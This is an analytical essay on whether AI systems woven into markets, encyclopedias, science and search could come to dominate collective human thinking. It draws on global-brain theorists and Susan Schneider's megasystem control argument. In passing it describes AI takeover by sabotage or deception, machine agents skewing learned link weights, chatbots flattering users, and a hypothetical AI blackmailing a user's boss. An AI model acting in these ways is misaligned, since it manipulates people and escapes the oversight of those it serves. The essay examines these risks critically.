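# Could AI systems built into collective human thinking come to dominate it?

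## What it would mean for AI to dominate collective thinking

Collective cognition is the gathering, filtering, combining and use of information by many people together, so that the result is not the work of any one person. Markets, encyclopedias, sciences, newsrooms and elections all work this way. The components of the collective are the people and machines that each do part of the processing. Machines such as tide gauges and stock exchange computers have long been components, but until recently few machines could read a document, pick out what is relevant to a question and write a reply. Large language models can do all three. Developers train these AI systems on huge amounts of text to produce language, and today's chatbots and agents run on them. People who ask whether such systems could come to dominate collective thinking often misunderstand each other, partly because "dominate" can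 describe several quite different situations.

### Three cases and four tasks

The price of wheat reflects more facts than any trader could list. A farmer who has seen blight in the next valley holds back grain, and a miller with a full order book bids more than last week. Their offers at an exchange help set a price that reflects both facts, though neither knows or needs to know what the other knows.

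A volunteer-written encyclopedia's article on malaria grows more slowly and in public. One editor adds a paragraph, another deletes an unsourced sentence, and two more argue for a week over the wording of the treatment section. After some years, the article may contain almost no sentences that one person wrote alone.

No single price or page records a scientific consensus. It forms as laboratories publish results, referees reject some of them, and other laboratories try to repeat the rest. At some point, without any announcement, specialists stop arguing about the findings and start building on them.

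All three involve the same four tasks, though different people do them in each.

| | Gathering | Filtering | Combining | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | Traders look for news of crops, orders and weather | Traders ignore rumours, and those who trust bad ones lose money | The exchange matches bids with offers | Farmers and millers plant, store or buy at the price |
| Encyclopedia article | Editors find books, papers and reports | Editors delete claims that lack a good source | Editors merge the rest into one text | Editors settle which version stands, and readers act on it |
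| Scientific consensus | Researchers run experiments and surveys | Referees and failed replications remove weak results | Reviewers pool the results that survive | Specialists treat the matter as closed, and committees write it into guidelines |

Deciding here includes both settling what a group takes to be true and choosing what it does about it. A group can let AI settle what it believes while still choosing for itself how to act.

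### What AI systems do now

AI has the most users in gathering information. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to OpenAI figures reported in dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). Google reaches even more people because it puts AI answers in a search engine they already use. Its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on the results page, passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to company figures reported in EconoTimes's *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that AI Mode, a separate AI feature of the search engine, had more than 1 billion monthly users. By the next quarter, Google's chatbot app, Gemini, had also reached one billion users, and the company was merging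 AI Overviews and AI Mode with ordinary search, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

These are the companies' own user counts, and they don't measure how much people rely on AI. Some are weekly and some monthly, the same person can appear in all of them, and somebody who scrolls past a summary without reading it presumably counts as a user. A comparison of queries would be more informative. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's product lead Adam Fry claimed that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five at Google. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out that OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison. An older outside estimate, by the firm Ahrefs, was about 12%, based on mid-2025 data.

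The AI systems that answer people's questions now often filter the sources too. Ten years ago, someone using a search engine chose from a page of links. An AI system that writes an answer makes much of that choice before the person sees anything. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) warn in *AI as Part of Self* that AI systems may combine search, filtering, synthesis and presentation in a single interface, which leaves people fewer occasions to judge a source for themselves. EconoTimes mentions a Pew study that gives some sign of this. People in the study clicked on conventional results less often when an AI summary appeared, though the study did not establish that the summaries caused the difference. Pichai says that Google's AI features send billions of clicks to websites every week, which is compatible with the Pew finding.

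For combining, the best available measure is how much text machines write. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detection programs on 5.1 million pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimated how often the programs missed AI text or wrongly flagged human text, and corrected for both errors. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or revised, and that this share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

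Other counts are lower. Pew Research Center, in *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), checked 490,000 English-language pages and found strong signs of AI authorship in about 10% of its July 2026 sample. Pew's focus on English cannot explain the gap, since Visokay and colleagues find more AI text in English than in other languages. Method probably explains much of it, because Pew reports the share that one detector flagged, without the kind of correction Visokay and colleagues use. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Pew puts the share at over one-third. This comes closest to a figure for new text, but it relies on the 10 to 15% of pages that carry a publication date, which Pew says are not a random subset of the web.

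AI text is more common on less central websites. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites into six groups by how many important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% in the least central, which includes small businesses and personal sites. The two least central groups account for nearly four-fifths of the growth in AI text. A count of pages therefore probably overstates how much machine-written text people come across on websites. It also leaves out the answers chatbots give in private. Newspapers show a similar pattern. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 that detected AI use in about 9% of them, mostly in small local outlets.

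Deciding is the task that AI systems have taken over least. OpenAI's agent Dots runs errands for individuals, such as booking restaurant tables, ordering groceries and, for some American subscribers, making purchases that they authorise. OpenAI also plans to give the agent its own email address so that it can take part in meetings, dpa-AFX reports, which comes a little closer to a group's decisions. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) define an epistemic AI agent as a system that pursues goals of knowledge without sustained human input and shapes what others come to know. Some of the work they have in mind already exists, such as encyclopedias written entirely by language models and AI systems that review scientific papers. They also sketch roles such as the archivist, an agent that reorganises stores of knowledge and so affects what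 later generations can find. For now, they describe these functions as human-led.

### A tool for one mind, or thinking spread over many

There are two ways to think about a person who reasons with a machine. In extended cognition, an artefact becomes part of one individual's thinking. An accountant who keeps all her clients' deadlines in her phone has put part of her memory there, and if she loses the phone, she has forgotten them. Gutoreva and colleagues contrast this with distributed cognition, which happens above the level of individual people. The standard case comes from Edwin Hutchins, who in the 1980s watched a crew navigate a naval vessel before satellite positioning. Allenby's 2021 essay *World Wide Weird* retells how several sailors with different training worked out the ship's position using devices, charts and books. No sailor or instrument contained the whole procedure, and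 the crew got the position by combining the parts that each one did.

The accountant can check her phone against a paper diary or stop using it, but a sailor can do his own part perfectly and still not see whether the ship's navigation as a whole is going wrong. Both cases apply to chatbots. Each user extends his or her own mind, and because over a billion people do so with the same few systems, the results combine in prices, articles and votes. Allenby likens people today to Hutchins's navigators, who are aware of parts of the system around them but not the whole. The idea of a global brain is a much larger version of this, in which people, computers and the links between them form one planet-wide system that processes information as a brain does. Allenby adds that in arrangements like the ship, people still supply the goals, while charts and instruments supply data, memory and calculation.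 Part of the worry about AI is that this division might not last.

### Four senses of dominance

AI could dominate a collective's thinking in four senses. Machines might do most of the processing (share of the work). The collective's beliefs might depend mainly on machine output (weight in conclusions). AI might have replaced people in setting the collective's goals (direction). Or people might no longer be able to undo any of this if they wanted to (irreversibility).

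An invented example helps to distinguish these. A town of 20,000 people on a tidal river must decide whether to build a £40 million flood barrier. The council's staff use AI systems to search old flood records, summarise 900 letters from residents, forecast water levels for the next fifty years and draft the report.

AI systems could do most of the work behind a town's forecast and still have less influence on what the town believes than one person's memory. Suppose they do perhaps nine-tenths of the work, measured in pages read, words written or hours saved. At a public meeting, a retired lock-keeper recalls that the harbour office moved the tide gauge in 1987, so the readings before and after do not match. An engineer confirms this and throws out the forecast, and the council relies on a hand survey instead.

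Now suppose nobody remembers the gauge. The forecast is that a once-in-a-century flood would put 600 houses under water. The engineer repeats the number, the local paper prints it, and residents who ask their own chatbots get it back because the chatbots find the paper's article. The town's belief now depends mainly on the machines. A fairly exact test of this is whether the belief would change a lot if the machines' reports were different and people's first-hand knowledge stayed the same, but hardly at all in the reverse case. The test has to trace each statement to its origin, since a resident who repeats a chatbot's number adds no first-hand knowledge. The test also shows that machines can have this much influence while doing little of the work. A single forecast that took four seconds to compute could settle the matter in a town that did everything else by hand.

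This kind of influence is not necessarily bad. No one can master every subject, so people depend on the testimony of others for much of what they know, as Marchal and colleagues note. A town that believes a good AI forecast is doing what it would have done with a good hydrologist's. The residents can also let AI systems determine what they believe about the river and still choose for themselves what to care about. They may accept the forecast in full and vote against the barrier because they would rather keep the river open to fishing boats and move 600 households uphill.

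AI could come to set the direction of collective thinking without having ambitions of its own. Suppose the council's planning software ranks projects by insured damage avoided per pound, because it can calculate that. Staff adopt the ranking to avoid months of argument. After ten years, the fishing boats, the salt marsh and the walk along the quay have dropped out of the planning documents. When the council asks the software to propose aims for the next plan, the software derives them from the previous plans. The town now pursues aims that no councillor chose and no resident asked for. Even then, the loss may be temporary. A new council can discard the list, hold six evenings of hearings and write its own aims, though this costs money and delays the next project by a year.

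Twenty years later, a large majority might vote to take the planning back and find that nothing changes. By then the county's last hydrologist has retired, and nobody has kept up the hand records. The bank that lends to towns accepts only applications in the software's format, and the barrier's gates run together with those of four other towns on a schedule that no one can operate by hand. The dominance has become irreversible because the town can no longer do this thinking without the software. A concrete barrier is also hard to undo, but a town can build one and still govern itself. A harmless kind of dominance can be irreversible too. If a town could never again search its archives by hand, it would always depend on machines for that work, but few people would mind if they still formed their own beliefs and chose their own aims.

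### Takeover and ownership

No machine overrides a vote in any of these versions. They differ from a takeover by force, in which an AI system seizes control against people's resistance through weapons, sabotage or deception. Either could happen without the other. The town could lose control of its direction to software that obeyed every instruction. A hostile system could in principle seize a power grid in a society that did nearly all of its thinking without machines. Arguments that AI systems will stay obedient therefore do not settle whether they could come to dominate collective thinking.

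Control by the companies that own the systems is easier to confuse with direction, because in both cases the town pursues aims that it did not choose. If the software firm tilts the forecast towards barriers because a sister company builds them, the town has lost influence to other people, who have reasons, can be sued and might change their minds. One can tell the two apart by checking whether someone at the firm decided to steer the town. In the invented town, no manager at the firm gave an instruction about the salt marsh, and most had never heard of it. The firm could perhaps have prevented the loss, and one may blame it for failing to, but the marsh did not disappear from the plans because the firm wanted it to.

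## Earlier accounts of a global mind made of people

In *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2012), Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, traces the comparison of society to a living body from Aristotle to the internet. In the older accounts, people do nearly all the thinking, while machines store or transmit the results. The machines' role grows as technology improves, and by the mid-1990s one of the field's founders expected a largely autonomous mind to form on the web. Heylighen is also a founder of the field, so he is partly describing his own side's work, and his history leads up to his own theory.

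### Bodies, libraries and layers of thought

The philosopher Herbert Spencer compared societies to animals in his *Principles of Sociology* (1876–1896). He argued that both become more complex as they grow, and that their parts come to depend more on each other. But he thought the resemblance did not extend to the mind. An animal's nervous system feels and thinks for the rest of its body, whereas every member of a society feels and thinks, and no separate organ does it for them.

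The comparison also made it easier to tell people to stay in their place. In the early fifth century BCE, as Heylighen recounts, the Roman consul Menenius Agrippa calmed rebellious plebeians by telling them that the hands should not rise against the other organs, because the whole body would die. Marxists later objected that talk of a social organism hides conflict, and free-market economists disliked the idea of individuals as cells. Both objections also apply to a global brain. Unlike a body, which has more or less one set of interests, a society has many, so anyone who calls society a brain has to explain whose aims it pursues.

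Other writers modelled their ideas on the library. In 1935 Paul Otlet, the Belgian founder of information science, imagined machinery that would register everything in the universe as it happened and project any passage onto a reader's own screen. Three years later the novelist H. G. Wells published *World Brain*, which proposed a permanent encyclopaedia that anyone on Earth could consult, with a large staff to index human knowledge and keep the index up to date. Both men were thinking of filing systems, microfilm and telephones, which can hold or send a text but cannot judge it. People would do the writing, selecting and indexing. Wells's staff would have greatly influenced what the world believed, but any dominance would have been by human editors. Wells also hoped that a shared encyclopaedia would give humanity a common purpose and dissolve its conflicts. Heylighen finds this too optimistic,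 because knowledge changes too much and depends too much on context for anyone to unify it centrally.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, saw the global mind as the next stage of evolution. The noosphere, a worldwide layer of thoughts, information and communication, would follow the biosphere, the layer of living things. In the noosphere, people supply the thoughts and means of communication connect them. According to Nonzero's *Artificial Intelligence and the Noosphere*, Teilhard may have arrived at the idea in conversation with the mathematician Édouard Le Roy, after both had heard the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky lecture on the biosphere. Teilhard wrote that every day makes it "a little more impossible for us to act or think otherwise than collectively". He meant this as good news, but someone who worries about irreversibility could use the same sentence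 as a warning.

Peter Russell, a physicist interested in Eastern religions, gave the idea its present name in *The Global Brain* (1982). In his account, networks would link people, who would develop their own minds, partly through meditation, until they could work together more deeply. The complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress later tried to quantify the change. Complex systems tend to jump to a new level of organisation once they have enough parts and fast enough links between them. He took the brain to have 10 billion neurons, and the Earth would soon have almost 10 billion people. Heylighen replies that the brain has more like 100 billion neurons, so the numbers don't match. Even if they did, that would not explain how the new level forms.

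Valentin Turchin, a Russian-American computer scientist, gave a more general account in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977). He described a "metasystem transition", the evolution of a higher level of control over things that used to run themselves. Cells, for example, once lived alone. Inside an animal they still feed and divide, but signals from the rest of the body largely determine when. Turchin predicted that people would similarly form a global "superbeing" by connecting their nervous systems directly. Machines would connect the brains, which would do the thinking. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a cell that joins a body gives up much of its independence.

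Evolutionary biologists agree that such transitions have happened, but consider them rare. A group whose members cooperate attracts free riders, who take the benefits and contribute nothing. In 1995 Heylighen and the social scientist Donald Campbell suggested how groups could overcome this problem. In groups whose members communicate closely, the majority tends to impose its views on the minority. A free rider is usually alone in the minority, so he faces strong pressure to conform. Groups with rules that favour cooperation then do better than other groups, and as communication spreads, cooperation can spread with it.

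Machines play a larger part in two further accounts. In *Metaman* (1993), the biologist Gregory Stock wrote that technology ties individuals into a superorganism, with railways and communication networks that grow much as arteries and nerves do. People still do the thinking, but they can hardly function as a whole without the machines that join them. The systems theorist Joël de Rosnay gave machines a share in the thinking as well. His "cybiont" is a planetary organism in which people live in symbiosis with the technology around them, and its higher intelligence comes from that partnership.

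### A web that learns from its readers

None of these accounts told an engineer what to build. Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen tried to do that in 1996 with a method they called web learning. Heylighen explains it in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, a list of questions and answers that he wrote in 2000, largely from discussions on the field's mailing list. The model is a rule about the brain that goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb. If two neurons fire in close succession, the connection between them gets stronger. Web learning applies this to pages:

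1. A reader opens two pages within a short time of each other.
2. The software adds weight to the link between them, or creates a link if there was none.
3. Each page displays only the links that have reached a minimum weight.
4. Links that readers rarely reinforce can drop out of sight.

Suppose page A is about malaria, page B about the history of quinine and page C about mosquito nets. In one month, 20 readers go from A to C and 3 go from A to B. If each visit adds one point to a link's weight and a link needs 5 points to appear, the software puts a link to C on page A, but not one to B, without an editor's involvement. The next reader can reach the page on nets with one click, even if the author of page A never thought of nets.

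Heylighen adds that web learning can remove only the links that the software created. If the author of page A had already linked to the quinine page, that link would stay.

The example also shows two problems. First, if ten times as many readers behave in the same way, the weights become 200 and 30, and both links pass the threshold. A system with a fixed threshold therefore ends up displaying almost every link unless old weights fade, as rarely used connections in the brain do. Second, displaying a link attracts clicks. Once C appears on page A, some readers will follow the link out of mild curiosity, and the software will count their visits as a preference for C. Over time, the weights come to reflect the software's earlier suggestions as well as readers' interests.

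Heylighen and Bollen wanted the web to "think" as well as learn. A software agent working for a reader would activate a page the reader liked and pass the activation along its links in proportion to their weights. If page A has only the two links in the example, C gets 20/23 of the activation (about 87%) and B gets the rest. Each page then passes activation on to its neighbours. The agent might find a useful report on the price of nets that a keyword search for "malaria" would miss because the report never mentions the word.

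Machines do a large share of the work in this design, since no person could count and update billions of links, but they have much less influence on the conclusions. If readers' interests changed, the links would change too, except where the software's own suggestions affected them. That makes web learning about the best case for a global brain that people control.

Web learning did not spread in the form its inventors wanted. Heylighen wrote in 2000 that it was easy on a single server but would need agreed standards across many, and he expected technical, economic and political difficulties in agreeing on them. A central database, like those of search engines, could avoid the problem, but he thought this would be a short-term solution because it fitted poorly with a brain that nobody owns. Central databases are still in use a quarter of a century later. In a 2011 interview for H+ Magazine,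 he said that his 1996 paper had more or less predicted recommendation systems and smartphones but had missed wikis. By then he saw commercial secrecy as a major obstacle, because outsiders could neither detect manipulation in companies' algorithms nor help improve them.

### Heylighen's reasons for expecting people to stay in control

In the Principia Cybernetica Web FAQ, Heylighen writes that no person, organisation or computer controls the global brain, but that everyone who takes part in it does. Both statements can be true, just as buyers and sellers together set the price of wheat though none of them controls it, but they leave him with a lot to explain. His reasons for confidence include arguments, whose premises readers can check, and analogies, which make the idea easier to picture but don't show that it is true.

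Heylighen argues first that the system has no goals apart from those of its users, because it arises from the knowledge, actions and preferences of everyone in it. It can also serve people with minority tastes, finding early jazz for one listener and baroque music for another. The argument is good when applied to web learning, because the software has only readers' choices to work with. It is weaker when machines contribute material of their own, or when their suggestions change what users prefer. Heylighen also discusses enabling the web's software to monitor and improve itself. He writes that people would then have to make sure it did not develop in a way they did not want, which suggests that its goals could differ from theirs.

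He next argues that the system only gives advice, which people are free to ignore. The exceptions are laws and standards that the worldwide community adopts, which people would have to obey as they obey laws now. This is a sound argument that an intelligent web cannot force anyone to do anything. But he adds that the advice will usually draw on far more experience than any individual has, so people will mostly be glad to follow it. In that case, the advice strongly influences their conclusions even if they remain free to ignore it.

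The mathematician and AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had founded the Global Brain Group with Heylighen in 1996, pressed him on this in the H+ Magazine interview. Heylighen said people would have as much freedom as they wanted, because they could either take a quick recommendation or think through the alternatives. Goertzel replied that nobody has time to notice every influence, and that a well-organised system might steer people more coherently than their present surroundings do. Heylighen answered that culture already supplies more than 99% of anyone's beliefs, mostly without their noticing, and that a global brain could at least keep a record of its reasons for people to examine.

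Goertzel then made what seems to me the better point, if one allows for how speculative it is.

Goertzel and Heylighen were habitual questioners who had grown up before the internet mattered. A society that relies on a global brain might produce few such people, leaving hardly anyone who wants the freedom it offers to everyone. Goertzel had no evidence that this was happening, and he noted that the internet had so far helped eccentrics as well as conformists.

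Heylighen's example of free choice is also out of date. He pointed to Google, which gave users a ranked list of pages rather than a single answer to accept or reject. Chatbots and AI summaries now give a single answer, and users who want alternatives have to think to ask for them.

Heylighen also argues that people could end the global brain by deciding to stop using the network. This is close to true by definition, but it gives people control only if they could really leave, and elsewhere in the FAQ he gives reasons to doubt that. He predicts that those who join will gain such an advantage that others will have to imitate them or fall behind, though a few may stay outside, as hermits do. Someone who left alone would therefore lose a large advantage without ending the global brain, which would require a great many people to leave together.

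The argument from diversity starts from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. A system can handle only as many kinds of problem as it has different responses. A thermostat that can only turn on the heating, for example, is useless in a heatwave. Heylighen applies this to collectives, arguing that if everyone made the same choices, the global brain would be no smarter than one person. He compares it to an ant colony, which would starve if every ant kept following the old trails after the food had run out. He also cites a simulation by N. Johnson in which more diverse approaches led to better collective solutions.

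All this supports the claim that a collective does worse when it loses its diversity. It doesn't show that the collective will keep that diversity, just as the risk of starvation doesn't guarantee that ants will explore. Ashby's principle also doesn't require the variety to be human, so machines with enough different responses would do as well. Heylighen expects web learning to protect diversity, since it only adds links and each community shapes its own part of the web. But his theory of cooperation relies on majorities that press minorities to conform, in their beliefs as well as their behaviour. Perhaps a society can be strict about cheating and still tolerate different ideas, but he doesn't explain what would keep the strictness from extending to ideas.

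He acknowledges that his comparison with a market is an analogy. Consumers' demand controls what the economy supplies, and he argues that the global brain will likewise generally do what people would like. He admits that markets also produce booms, busts, inequality and pollution, and that governments use rules and taxes to limit them. He writes that the global brain might need something similar, probably from a supranational body that represents all users, such as the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. The analogy therefore gives his claim less support than he wants. A market consists entirely of people's choices and can still produce results few would choose, and in his version people's control depends partly on a regulator to correct those results.

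The final and weakest reason comes from evolution. Heylighen writes that evolution reuses what works as a tested building block in the next metasystem transition. He argues that the human brain is the product of millions of years of trial and error, so the future belongs to those who build on it. In his words, "something plus brain will be always greater than just something", and he concludes that control will always remain in human hands.

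This is an analogy between biological evolution and technology, plus a slogan. Mitochondria are an awkward case for the analogy. They supply our cells with energy and descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. They survived because they worked, but they do not run the cell. A part can survive a transition and still lose its independence, as Turchin's definition would lead us to expect. The formula may also fail. It holds if the machine can ignore the brain without any loss whenever the brain is wrong. If the brain slows things down or overrules good answers with bad ones, the pair can do worse than the machine alone, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

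### Doubts about large machines

Heylighen traced the fear that machines would replace people from Karel Čapek, whose 1921 work introduced the word "robot", to an article by Bill Joy in *Wired*. He considered this fear groundless for a global brain, which was meant to add to human intelligence. He was more open to mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's suggestion that an AI able to create a more intelligent AI might trigger a "singularity", a change after which the old rules no longer apply. Heylighen thought this was somewhat like a global brain becoming intelligent enough to improve its own thinking.

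A doubt closer to his own terms appears on an undated slide by Hibbard, *Large Machines in the Global Brain*. Hibbard claims that the largest nodes of a growing global brain must eventually be machines, and that their size will give them a strong influence on its values. He adds that this rightly frightens many people, given how long people have struggled for a broad say in their society's values. He doesn't explain on the slide why the largest nodes must be machines, but the obvious reason is that engineers can keep adding hardware to a computer, while a person's brain stays the same size.

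If the web learned from use, as Heylighen proposed, an AI system could gain influence by using it more than people do. His algorithms would not register who a visitor was, partly to protect privacy. Suppose one company's software agents open the malaria page and then the quinine page (B) 200 times in a month. The link to B now has a weight of 203, against 20 for the link to C, although human readers preferred C by 20 to 3. The rules are the same, and every human visit still counts. Heylighen's argument that the system's goals come from its users still holds in a sense, but one of those users is now a machine that counts for more than all the others together. Spencer had argued that societies differ from animals because they have no organ that thinks for the rest, but a large enough machine could become one.

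Goertzel had expected early on that machines would play the larger part. In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an essay from the mid-1990s, he predicted a "global Web mind" that would develop in two phases. At first it would be separate from people, who would interact with it through their computers. Later it would incorporate most or all of them and become a collective of people and machines. Web pages would serve as its neurons, or clusters of neurons, and links as its synapses.

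Goertzel chose the web because a supercomputer quickly becomes outdated. Suppose engineers started wiring together 100,000 of the best chips in 1996 and took three years to finish. Chip speed doubles about every 18 months, so the machine would match only 25,000 of the latest chips by 1999 and about 6,500 by 2002. The web avoids this problem because its users keep replacing their own computers. In his plan, people maintain the hardware and supply much of the content, while the intelligence comes from the way software agents work together. He stressed that clever agents would also need the right organization, just as brain tissue must be connected in the right way to form a brain.

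By 2011 he expected artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, to join the global brain (GB) and eventually "dominate the GB's dynamics". People would have helped develop minds that outgrew them, and some of those minds would then leave human affairs behind. Heylighen disagreed, telling H+ Magazine that an AI on its own could not solve many real problems without the vast store of data that people generate. He argued that intelligence needs constant contact with a complicated world, and that the people and sensors already in the network were the best way to get it.

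His reply gives good reason to think that machines would need people, at least for a long time, but little reason to think that people would stay in charge. People could go on supplying observations to a system whose conclusions, and even goals, came from somewhere else. Goertzel granted that nobody knew what would happen.

### The same writers after ChatGPT

Language models don't fit neatly into the old division between global brain research and AI. In 2000, Heylighen distinguished the two by their aims. AI researchers wanted to build an independent intelligence but struggled to give it enough knowledge, whereas a global brain could start from what was already in documents and people's heads. Developers of language models later solved much of this problem by training on those same documents. The resulting systems draw on collective human knowledge, as Heylighen wanted, but compose their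 own answers.

Russell welcomed language models. Soon after ChatGPT's release, he wrote in *An Intelligent Global Brain* that the network had until then held "just data" and that AI was adding a new dimension. He noted that users might start to feel there was a person behind the answers, perhaps the same person for everyone, and wondered where that would lead. Gregory Stock, speaking with Sadie Stock in *Large Language Models* (2023), described a thinning membrane between the individual mind and the global one. The Stocks expected language models to erode the sense that individual thought comes first, and asked how people might nudge the development toward serving humans. The philosopher Susan Schneider has since revived the idea of a global brain, now with AI services at its centre, and treats it as a danger.

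Goertzel was still discussing the global brain in 2025, in a conversation that the Lifeboat Foundation (2025) posted, but his recent interviews cover other parts of the problem. In Web3 CMO Stories' *Creating Benevolent Decentralized AGI at SingularityNET*, he distinguishes the breadth of language models from true general intelligence, and the host suggests in a summary that machines could automate most of the economy without general intelligence. If so, the artificial part of a global brain could do a very large share of society's work before the minds Goertzel predicted come into existence. He also sees a growing tension between big technology companies and open, decentralised systems, according to Invisible Machines' *Ben Goertzel on the Decentralization of AI*. This is much like Heylighen's worry about secret algorithms in 2011.

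Heylighen restated his confidence in more detail in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). He argues that living things have drives because natural selection eliminated those that failed to maintain themselves. Competition for resources also gave many animals, including people, a desire to dominate. Language models have no such history. Developers and users select them for usefulness, and their goals come from whoever gives them a task. He argues that they therefore have no motive to enslave or exterminate anyone. He still expects a global brain in which people and AI make up for each other's limitations, partly because AI depends on people to investigate the world. In the subtitle of a March 2026 post in his newsletter, *The Self-Organizing Universe*, he describes people's role as growing information rather than consuming it.

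The argument is more careful than the old slogan about brains, but parts of it are too confident. Heylighen claims that models trained on human writing will not produce unethical continuations because these are so improbable. Yet in the same paper he warns that an AI trying to save a user's job might look for material with which to blackmail the user's boss, and he wants developers to train against this. The claim and the warning cannot both be quite right. He also writes that these systems take on the values of their users or their designers, who work for a handful of companies. In the 2000 account, the goals were to come from everyone in the network, and designers had no special place.

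Even if Heylighen is right about motives, he has answered only the fear of a takeover. Planning software came to direct the town with the tidal river without having any motives, and a forecast can settle what people believe in the same way. In the 2026 paper, Heylighen himself warns that AI systems tend to flatter because they are judged by their usefulness, and that they can confirm people in unrealistic beliefs until those beliefs become extreme. Web learning sent readers to pages that other people had found worth reading, whereas a flattering chatbot can repeat a reader's own opinion. The reader may then mistake that opinion for the judgement of everyone whose writing the chatbot was trained on.

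## The view that networked AI becomes a mind with people as its parts

Susan Schneider, of Florida Atlantic University, imagines an artificial brain that has people among its parts, whereas Heylighen imagined a global brain made of people, with AI to help them. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), she argues that such a system will probably exist within a decade, if it does not exist already. This is one of the strongest claims about AI and collective thinking, because an artificial brain could set a society's direction as well as do most of its processing.

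### The Global Brain Argument

Schneider's argument runs as follows:

1. AI keeps improving until at least one "hyperintelligent" system exists.
2. At least one hyperintelligent system is a global brain, with an integrated presence across the internet that includes leading apps and search engines or cooperates with them.
3. People connect to this system so that information flows both ways.
4. If all of this happens, the connected people become part of a global brain.

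She concludes that connected people become part of a global brain.

Hyperintelligence includes superintelligence, which would outdo people at everything, but also what Schneider calls savant systems, general-purpose AIs that far exceed people in some abilities and fall well short in others. A chatbot, for example, can write ten pages in seconds and still invent a source or flatter its user. She therefore considers hyperintelligence to be here already. She also doubts that AI will ever match people ability by ability, because engineers would have to weaken the skills in which it is already ahead. This is a useful warning against waiting for human-level AI before worrying. But if ordinary chatbots are hyperintelligent, the existence of hyperintelligence does little to support her conclusion.

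Most of the argument depends on the claim that one of these systems is a global brain. Schneider defines a global brain as a hyperintelligent artificial system that

- is a complex adaptive system, which means that its many parts adjust to each other and to their surroundings without one part directing everything, as in an economy
- draws on a large amount of internet content
- has many of the human brain's kinds of ability, such as attention, memory, prediction and face recognition
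- includes "nodes", which are concrete things such as data centres, sensors and human users
- either makes decisions and forms goals of its own, or is under an organisation's control.

Her example is a future "Alphabet Global Brain", named after Google's parent company. Google's mail, search, maps and translation already share databases and language models, and adjust to information from one another. Schneider expects companies and governments to keep joining such services together because they are more useful when integrated. Drivers want a car that works with their phone, and a surveillance agency wants software that can match a face to a voice and a text message. General-purpose AI makes these connections easier. She calls the result an AI megasystem, meaning many interconnected AI services that behave as one larger system. It could belong to one company or form from several competitors'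 services.

### What people do in the network, and what they lose

A humidity detector only sends information to the network, which makes it a one-way node, or "u-node". A person is usually a dynamical node, or "d-node", which both sends information and changes in response to what comes back. Someone who watches a video for 40 seconds reveals something about her tastes. The platform's software uses this to pick the next video, which affects her mood, her opinions and what she watches afterwards. A phone is enough for Schneider's argument, although she also discusses brain implants at some length. The argument doesn't require the phone to be part of its owner's mind, as it would be in extended cognition, because a person can be part of a large system that isn't part of her.

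The whole may then behave in ways that nobody expected from its parts. Schneider follows the philosopher David Chalmers in calling this weak emergence. For example, each bird in a flock adjusts to the birds near it, and the flock moves as if it had a leader. An observer with enough computing power could in principle work out the flock's path from the birds' behaviour. Schneider's argument doesn't require strong emergence, in which no one could derive the behaviour of the whole from its parts even in principle.

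Schneider adds a less familiar idea, "dissolvence", from a 2000 paper by Bernard Testa and Lemont Kier. When parts form a whole with new abilities, they lose some of the freedom they had separately. For example, ten singers who can each choose any of 12 notes have about 62 billion possible combinations. If they sing in unison, they must all choose the same note, which leaves 12 options, but people can hear the tune across a square. She thinks people in a global brain might give up freedoms much as the cells in Turchin's account do when they join a body.

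Dissolvence is real, but it is not much of a warning sign by itself. It matters which freedoms people lose and whether they could have refused. Drivers who all keep to the left give up half of the road, but this lets them travel at 60 miles an hour without hitting each other. Few drivers want that freedom back, and nobody would infer from their coordination that traffic has a mind.

### Leashed and autonomous brains

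Schneider calls a global brain "leashed" if an organisation controls it, and autonomous if it has developed goals or behaviour that its owners did not choose and perhaps cannot understand. A system could be a mixture, with a company in charge most of the time and some parts acting independently. She does not think a global brain has to be bad, since it might work like Wells's encyclopaedia or warn people of floods and epidemics. But a government could use a leashed one to watch everybody, in which case officials would dominate collective thinking. The artificial part would direct a society only if the global brain were autonomous.

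Networked AI may also be hard to control. The usual control problem in AI concerns one system that becomes too clever for its makers to control. Developers work on it by testing a chatbot, releasing it cautiously and retraining it if it misbehaves. Schneider's megasystem control problem arises when many systems from different developers interact. She compares testing each system separately to studying one bird to explain a flock.

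The town on the tidal river could run into this problem. Suppose one firm's software operates the flood barrier and another's operates a reservoir upstream. The reservoir releases water when its software forecasts an open barrier, and the barrier closes when its software forecasts a release. Both programs have passed their tests, but on the first stormy night they react to each other's forecasts, and the gates open and close until morning. Neither firm can find a fault in its own product, and neither has the authority to change the other's. This is a serious problem even though nothing in the example has a mind, so Schneider's warning about control doesn't depend on the rest of her argument.

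It is also hard to tell where such a network begins and ends, which Schneider calls the network identification problem. One app may serve several networks that each use its data differently. Some members of a network may be secret, including what she calls shadow megasystems, in which a state's AI draws on data from public services. Users therefore cannot know how many global brains they belong to, and specialists might not know either. This affects what users can reasonably believe. If two chatbots give the same answer, a user may take one as confirmation of the other when both answers came from the same source.

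### Is feedback enough?

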